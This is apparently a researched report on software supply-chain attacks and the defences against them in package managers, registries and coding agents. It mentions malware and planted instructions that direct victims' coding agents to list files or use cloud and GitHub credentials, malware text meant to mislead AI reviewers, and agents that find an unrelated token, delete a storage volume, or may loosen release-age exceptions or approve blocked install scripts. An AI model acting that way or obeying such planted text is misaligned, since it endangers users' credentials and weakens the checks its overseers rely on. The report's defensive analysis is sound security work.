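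The headline of Landymore (2026), *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding*, attributes the hack to vibe coding, in which people let AI write most of the code. Constantin describes only "an internal AI tool", which could be a coding agent or an assistant for running servers or answering staff questions. An outside expert quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* also refers to the company's AI tools in general. The fake interview and the malware in the coding test would have worked at a company that used no AI.

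### Whether attackers have used a victim's agent to spend the victim's tokens

No public case clearly shows an attacker getting a victim's own coding agent to use the victim's tokens successfully. The s1ngularity malware asked agents only to list files and used ordinary code for everything else. The Binance case may prove to be an example, but that depends on what the tool was and whose credentials it used.

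Attackers have tried at least twice to use victims' credentials through planted instructions. The instructions in Amazon Q's extension would have needed the user's cloud credentials, and those in the second malicious version of the Trivy scanner's extension would have needed the victim's GitHub login. Neither attempt is known to have succeeded.

Most attackers have had little reason to use an agent at this stage. The intruders at Grafana Labs and in the UNC6426 case already had working credentials and could use them directly, without depending on a model that might refuse.

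## Which protections work, and where they failed

Jha and colleagues reviewed 142 studies on the security of AI-assisted programming and found that most proposed defences rely on the model's own judgement. The protections that could have stopped the documented attacks are mostly settings in package managers, registries and build services, which apply equally whether a person or an agent runs the command.

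### Waiting before installing a new version

A release-age rule makes the package manager skip versions that are only hours or days old and install an older compatible one. It works if somebody finds the malware and the registry removes it before the wait ends. When pnpm's developers introduced their rule in 2025, they wrote that registries usually remove malicious versions within an hour, but several well-known ones stayed up much longer.

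| Malicious release | Time before removal or quarantine |
|---|---|
| LiteLLM | 2 hours 32 minutes |
| telnyx | 3 hours 42 minutes |
| Nx's main package, August 2025 | 4 hours 12 minutes |
| Some of Nx's smaller packages | More than 11 hours |
| indexed-btree, a lookalike package | Up to about three months |

A one-day wait would have been enough for all of these except indexed-btree. The cases may not be typical, because longer attacks have more victims and get more attention.

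The rule failed at Nx because the project used pnpm 10.14, which ignored the setting without a warning. Hsu recommends an automated check that stops the build if pnpm is too old to enforce the rule.

Upgrading can cause a similar failure. Kochan, pnpm's lead maintainer, explains in *pnpm 11.0* that version 11 no longer reads most settings from the file where that project kept its rule. A team that upgraded without moving the rule would lose its seven-day wait and get pnpm's one-day default. pnpm offers a tool that makes most of the changes an upgrade needs.

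That default dates from April 2026, according to Stephane Robert's blog, and it doesn't always block new versions. Kochan writes that they "won't be resolved until they're at least 1 day old." But if pnpm selects a version less than a day old in the default mode, it adds that version to the project's list of exceptions, shows a message and continues, according to the release notes for *pnpm 11.1.3*. This probably happens when no older version meets the project's requirements.

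pnpm becomes strict if the user sets a waiting period, even one of the same length. At an interactive terminal, it then lists every version that is too new, including indirect dependencies, and asks once whether to continue. Where nobody can answer, as in a build pipeline, it stops the install. An agent that runs commands without an interactive terminal would also get the refusal.

The agent might then try to solve the problem by adding an exception, because the list of exceptions is in a project file it can usually edit. A company that relies on the rule should therefore have a person review changes to that list. Since version 11.1.3, pnpm has also checked the exact versions a project has already recorded, so a colleague or agent using weaker settings can't pass on a version that is too new.

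npm has offered a release-age rule since February 2026, but Robert's blog notes that it is off by default. The changelog for version 12 from npm adds a way to exempt packages, and a warning when the rule blocks a security fix. Dependabot, GitHub's service for proposing dependency updates, has waited three days by default since July 2026. GitHub exempts security updates from this delay.

Such exemptions matter because, as Sharma and colleagues point out, delays lengthen the time a project runs with flaws that a newer release has already fixed. Waiting also helps only if somebody else examines the new version. Automated scanners do this for many packages, but the LiteLLM malware was discovered because a user's machine froze. If every user had waited a day, researchers might have found it later.

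A rule can also miss some installs. In the LiteLLM case, a rule set in the engineer's main project would not have covered the plugin that fetched the malware. The rule would have to apply to every tool on the machine that fetches packages. Even then, it would not cover editor extensions, which update through their own stores.

### Turning off install scripts

pnpm stopped running dependencies' install scripts by default in January 2025, and npm did the same eighteen months later. The release notes for *pnpm 10* describe this as a breaking change to increase security.

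npm 12 goes beyond ordinary install scripts. As GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026) explains, it also blocks a build step that npm used to start by itself for some packages. Unless the project allows it, npm now refuses dependencies that come from a Git repository or a web address instead of the registry. In its earlier notice, GitHub gave a reason for the Git restriction, which was that such a dependency could run code even if the user had turned scripts off.

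Programmers can list the packages whose scripts npm would block and approve those they trust. npm saves the approvals with the project, so colleagues share them. The block covers dependencies' scripts but not the project's own, so it doesn't stop hostile setup scripts or start-up hooks in a downloaded project.

The s1ngularity malware and the unauthorised Cline release both depended on install scripts, and both came before npm 12. Under npm 12's new default, installing the packages would not have run the attackers' code unless the project had already approved those packages' scripts.

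The Nx contributor's pnpm already blocked ordinary install scripts, yet the TanStack malware ran. Hsu writes that the malware used a "prepare" script, which normally gets a package's source code ready for use. According to the release notes for *pnpm 10.26*, that version was the first to block these scripts in packages fetched from Git repositories. If the malware arrived that way, the contributor missed two protections by using an old version of pnpm, which also ignored the release-age rule. Version 10.26 had been available for about five months by then.

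An agent with permission to run commands can weaken this protection too, by approving a script that npm has blocked. If a package doesn't work without its build step, approving the script is an obvious fix, and for some packages it is the right one. As with exceptions to a release-age rule, a person should review the change before it reaches the shared project.

Blocking install scripts may also delay an attack only briefly. After installing a charting package, an agent usually runs the program to see whether the chart appears, and hostile code in the package itself would run then.

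Turning off install scripts can help even if it delays hostile code by only a few minutes. In Bagmar and Saraf's tests, agents often flagged a wrong package only after installing it. With scripts off, that warning could still come before any hostile code had run.

### A package that did not need an install script

The malicious npm package indexed-btree, discovered in September 2026, showed the limits of blocking install scripts because its malicious code started when a program used one of the library's ordinary functions, rather than during installation. The Hacker News' *Malicious npm Package indexed-btree Hid Its Loader in Runtime Code Before Removal* (2026) reports the security company Checkmarx's finding that the package imitated sorted-btree, a legitimate library for keeping data in order. The malware sent details of the machine to the attacker, fetched more code and then removed its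 own traces.

The package had millions of downloads, a surprising number for an unknown copy of another library. Automated downloads can inflate such counts, so the total may be a poor guide to how many machines ran the malware. The attacker may have made about €231,000 in cryptocurrency. Checkmarx linked at least ten other packages to the same operation, and npm has removed them all.

The Hacker News presents indexed-btree as a response to npm 12. The attacker uploaded it on 18 June, nine days after GitHub announced the change and almost three weeks before version 12 came out. That is possible, but the timing does not prove it, since attackers had already managed without install scripts in the malicious versions of debug and chalk in 2025.

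A short release-age rule would not have protected people who installed indexed-btree in August, when it was already weeks old. Checkmarx recommends watching what packages do as they run. Restricting what a running program can read would also limit the damage, including from malware that nobody has detected yet.

### Provenance and the pipeline behind it

Checking provenance helps when an attacker publishes from outside the project's usual pipeline. The s1ngularity attackers did this with a stolen token, and their versions had no provenance, so a package manager that required it would have refused them. pnpm has an optional policy that rejects a version if the evidence of its origin is weaker than for earlier versions of the same package.

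The check fails when the attacker controls the real pipeline, as at TanStack. The June 2026 attack on Red Hat's packages was similar. Boost Security's *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* describes how attackers used a maintainer's account to put a counterfeit release process on short-lived branches of the code. npm's trusted publishing accepted the resulting packages. Red Hat had protected its main branch, but this didn't stop the attack because the attackers never touched that branch.

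A third case followed in September. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* that the security company CloudSEK linked the campaign to another compromised npm package with valid provenance. An agent that treats valid provenance as proof of safety would have accepted the malicious packages in all three cases.

The Hacker News' *GitHub Tightens npm Publishing After Flaw Left 1,500+ Packages Vulnerable to Hijacking* (2026) explains that SlugFest, the flaw Bloom Security found in trusted publishing, affected only repositories that had never published a version of the package. If a maintainer authorised a repository, never published from it and later renamed it, anyone who registered the old name on GitHub could publish the maintainer's package.

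Zorz (2026), in *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover*, adds that the attacker's release would carry valid provenance for the attacker's repository. That repository would have the name the maintainer had once registered, so someone who checked only the name would see nothing wrong. GitHub permanently retires the names of some busy repositories, but Bloom says its count already excludes them.

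GitHub announced its fix on 2 October 2026. A new authorisation now expires after 48 hours unless the project publishes successfully from the repository. The first release ties the authorisation to the repository's permanent ID, so a later owner of the name can't use it. Zorz notes that GitHub has not said whether it also tied authorisations used before the change to permanent IDs. Bloom tested the attack only on its own packages and does not know whether anyone else used it.

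The repair would not have stopped the TanStack attack, because the attacker used the right repository. Other changes at GitHub address it more directly. Since June 2026, automated runs that outsiders can trigger have been able to read the cache that release pipelines use, but not write to it. GitHub also changed its standard download step to refuse outsiders' code in the most commonly attacked kinds of run, unless the project opts out.

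Either change would probably have stopped the TanStack attack, and the cache restriction might also have stopped the attack on Cline. GitHub also announced that, from 2 December 2026, all public repositories would by default block the kind of run that the TanStack attacker exploited.

Some programmers want maintainers to sign packages personally. InfoQ (2026) reports that npm has declined this for a decade, saying it would deter contributors. A personal signature would have helped at TanStack if the maintainers had kept their keys out of the pipeline, but it would help less if a credential stealer stole the key from a maintainer's laptop.

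### Tokens that expire, and tokens that stay locked away

A short token lifetime helps only if the token expires before an attacker uses it. The TanStack malware's operators used the Nx contributor's GitHub token within about a minute. The s1ngularity attackers used Nx's npm token two days after stealing it, so a token with npm's current default lifetime of seven days could still have worked. An attacker probably had Cline's npm token for at least a week before the unauthorised release, so a seven-day token would probably have expired.

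npm has removed many of its longest-lived tokens. The OpenJS Foundation, which supports JavaScript projects, told maintainers that npm would cancel all tokens of its older "classic" type from 9 December 2025. It also warned that npm would cut short any newer token due to last beyond 3 February 2026.

GitHub has limited what a thief can do with a stolen npm token that skips two-factor authentication. Before July 2026, the thief could use it to create more tokens or add a maintainer, and so keep control after the victim cancelled the stolen token. GitHub's *Restricting npm bypass-2FA granular access tokens* (2026) announced that these actions now need a second factor.

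The ban planned for January 2027 on publishing directly with such tokens should slow worms that spread through npm. It won't stop worms that plant start-up hooks in repositories, because those use GitHub tokens, which the ban does not affect.

Hsu lists three ways the malware could have obtained the contributor's token: reading it from a file, getting it through GitHub's command-line tool, or taking it from a running program's memory. Nx does not know which one the malware used. Hsu believes that having a password manager supply the token only at the moment of use defends against all three. Nx now forbids contributors to use GitHub's tool directly.

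This protection would also have kept the PocketOS agent from finding a powerful token in an unrelated file. But agents make it harder to use well. A person may run GitHub's tool a few times a day, while an agent may run it dozens of times in one session. If the user has to unlock the password manager each time, they will be tempted to leave it unlocked, which is the condition the Nx Console malware needed.

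After credentials are stolen, a fast response depends on being able to revoke them all at once. In June 2026 GitHub gave its enterprise customers a way to immediately revoke all of one user's credentials. That could prevent an oversight like the one at Grafana Labs, where staff replaced many credentials but missed one. It would only help if the missed credential belonged to a user rather than a program. The victim should still disconnect the infected machine before revoking credentials.

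### A person's approval before a release

*Hardening GitHub Actions Against Insider Threats* (Zanki, 2026), a guide from the security company Socket, covers release approvals as well as revocation. Since May 2026, npm has offered a form of approval called staged publishing. A pipeline can upload a version, but the public can't install it until a maintainer approves it with a second factor. Maintainers can now approve a version only after npm has scanned it for malware, according to GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026).

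This is the most direct protection against what happened at TanStack. The attacker's 84 versions would have needed a maintainer's approval instead of reaching users within minutes. A maintainer who had just merged two fixes might have expected a release, but probably not two new versions of each of 42 packages.

An approver is less likely to notice malware inside an expected release. Tensorlake's infected release came from the project's own pipeline, so someone asked to approve it might have checked only that the version number and timing looked right. Approval works best when the approver also checks what changed since the previous version.

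Staged publishing requires one maintainer's approval, which is weaker protection than requiring a second person to agree. Nx now requires releases of its extension to be approved by someone other than the person who started them. Many packages have only one maintainer and can't adopt this rule. The OpenJS Foundation also warns that publishing by hand can slow down larger teams.

An agent with its user's npm token may be able to upload a version for approval, but it should not be able to approve one. This protection is weaker if a program on the same machine generates the second-factor codes, because an agent or malware may be able to read them. GitHub has moved new npm users to passkeys, which usually require the person to touch or unlock a device.

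The main weakness is adoption. According to InfoQ, npm makes only the moderate changes automatically, while staged and trusted publishing remain optional and unevenly adopted. A programmer or agent installing a charting package can't assume its maintainer has turned them on.

### Approval prompts and sandboxes

Many agents ask for approval before running a command, but these prompts would probably not have stopped the best-known attacks. The TanStack packages had the right names and came from the right registry, and the command that fetched the LiteLLM malware might not have named LiteLLM.

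Prompts are more useful when the harm is visible in the command. At PocketOS, a person who saw that the agent was about to delete a storage volume might well have stopped it. pnpm's strict mode has a better prompt for installs. It appears only when a version is too new and names every such version, so people are more likely to read it than a routine request to run an install.

A malicious version of a trusted package is hard to detect, both for a person and for the model that reviews actions in Claude Code's auto mode, because the command that installs it looks normal. Jha and colleagues warn that if a person approves only the finished result, a mistake may already have reached systems that other people use.

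A sandbox can keep tokens out of reach of malware that nobody has recognised, provided the agent has one and it is turned on. But an agent's sandbox is meant for the commands the agent runs. In the LiteLLM case, the editor started the plugin that fetched the malware, and the poisoned Nx Console extension ran inside the editor. Guarding against such attacks means restricting the editor as well, or keeping valuable credentials off the machine.

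Limits on outgoing network traffic can stop malware from sending out stolen data. A list of allowed destinations might have blocked the messaging network that the TanStack malware used. It would have helped less against s1ngularity, which posted the stolen data to GitHub, a site programmers need. GitHub is testing a firewall for its build service. So far it only records outgoing traffic, which could help a company notice a theft, but GitHub plans to add blocking later.

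### Checks placed before an agent's installs

Sharma and colleagues built YUL, a tool that checks each dependency an agent tries to add. It intercepts the change before it reaches the disk and looks up the package in the registry. If the version is out of date or the package does not exist, YUL blocks the change and tells the agent what to correct. It then checks the agent's next attempt.

| Agent | Stale runs with YUL | Ended on the latest release |
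|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 5.5 | 42 | 39 (93%) |
| OpenCode with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 54 | 52 (96%) |

Sharma and colleagues say YUL guarantees that agents use only the latest versions. This is slightly too strong, since five of the 96 runs ended differently, but the results are still good evidence that agents respond to a specific refusal. A written instruction is easier to ignore. In one run without YUL, DeepSeek saw the latest version of a database package but chose a much older one "for predictability".

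YUL does not check whether a package is malicious. If an attacker has registered an invented name, YUL accepts the package because it exists. It could also make a new attack worse, because it would direct an agent from a safe older version to a malicious one published six minutes earlier.

OpenSSF's guide for AI code assistants has a similar problem. It recommends telling the agent to "prefer the latest stable release", according to Sharma and colleagues. That advice makes sense for avoiding known vulnerabilities, but it conflicts with a release-age rule. A tool like YUL could avoid the conflict by requesting the newest version that is at least a few days old, with an exception for security fixes.

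Safe Chain, a free tool from the security company Aikido, comes closer to what is needed to prevent credential theft. It runs in front of npm and some other package managers, checks each package for malware before it is installed, and enforces a waiting period on new versions. Socket Firewall, made by the company Socket, has a similar purpose. These tools can protect installs by an agent as well as by a person, as long as the agent's commands pass through them.

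The waiting period matters because a check for known malware only catches malware that somebody has already found. In three of the documented installs, the malicious version was new.

| Install | Age of the malicious version | Public report by then |
|---|---|---|
| Grafana Labs' build server (TanStack) | About 1 minute | No |
| FutureSearch's editor plugin (LiteLLM) | 6 minutes | No |
| Nx contributor's machine (TanStack) | 77 minutes | Yes, for almost an hour |

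A check against current malware reports could have protected the Nx contributor. At Grafana Labs and FutureSearch, either the check would have had to recognise the malware without relying on reports, or the waiting period would have had to block it.

### Agents that help find malicious packages

Coding agents can also help defenders, and the LiteLLM case is the best-documented example. Claude Code found the malicious package for FutureSearch's engineer, but only after the engineer had rejected its first explanation. The engineer already suspected something was wrong, and the agent probably made the search faster.

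Bagmar and Saraf found that Sonnet 4.6 could recognise a malicious package it had installed, which suggests that a harness could make a security review a separate step before each install. The experiments don't show how many harmless packages the model would also flag, and a programmer who gets frequent false alarms may turn the review off.

Malware such as Hades already contains text meant to mislead AI reviewers or make them refuse to examine it, so the harness should also block a package if the model refuses.

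### Protections against the documented incidents

The table assumes that each protection was working and switched on, which it often was not.

| Protection | Would probably have stopped | Would not have stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Release-age rule of at least one day, on every tool that fetches packages | The TanStack installs at Nx, OpenAI and Grafana Labs; the LiteLLM install at FutureSearch | indexed-btree once it was a day old; the poisoned Nx Console extension |
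| Install scripts off by default, including for packages from Git | s1ngularity's npm installs; Cline's unauthorised release; probably the TanStack malware | indexed-btree; the MemTensor plug-in |
| Required provenance | s1ngularity's malicious versions | TanStack; Red Hat; GHAPPIER |
| Token supplied only at the moment of use | The easiest theft of the Nx contributor's GitHub token; the PocketOS agent's discovery of a token | Theft of the publishing credential inside TanStack's pipeline |
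| A person's approval for each release | The TanStack, Cline and Nx Console releases | The tampered Claude Code extension, which the attacker put directly in Cursor's cache |
| Sandbox around the agent's commands | Theft of tokens outside the sandbox by a package the agent installs | The LiteLLM plugin and Nx Console, which the editor started |
| Check against current malware reports | The TanStack install on the Nx contributor's machine | The installs at Grafana Labs and FutureSearch, which came before any report |
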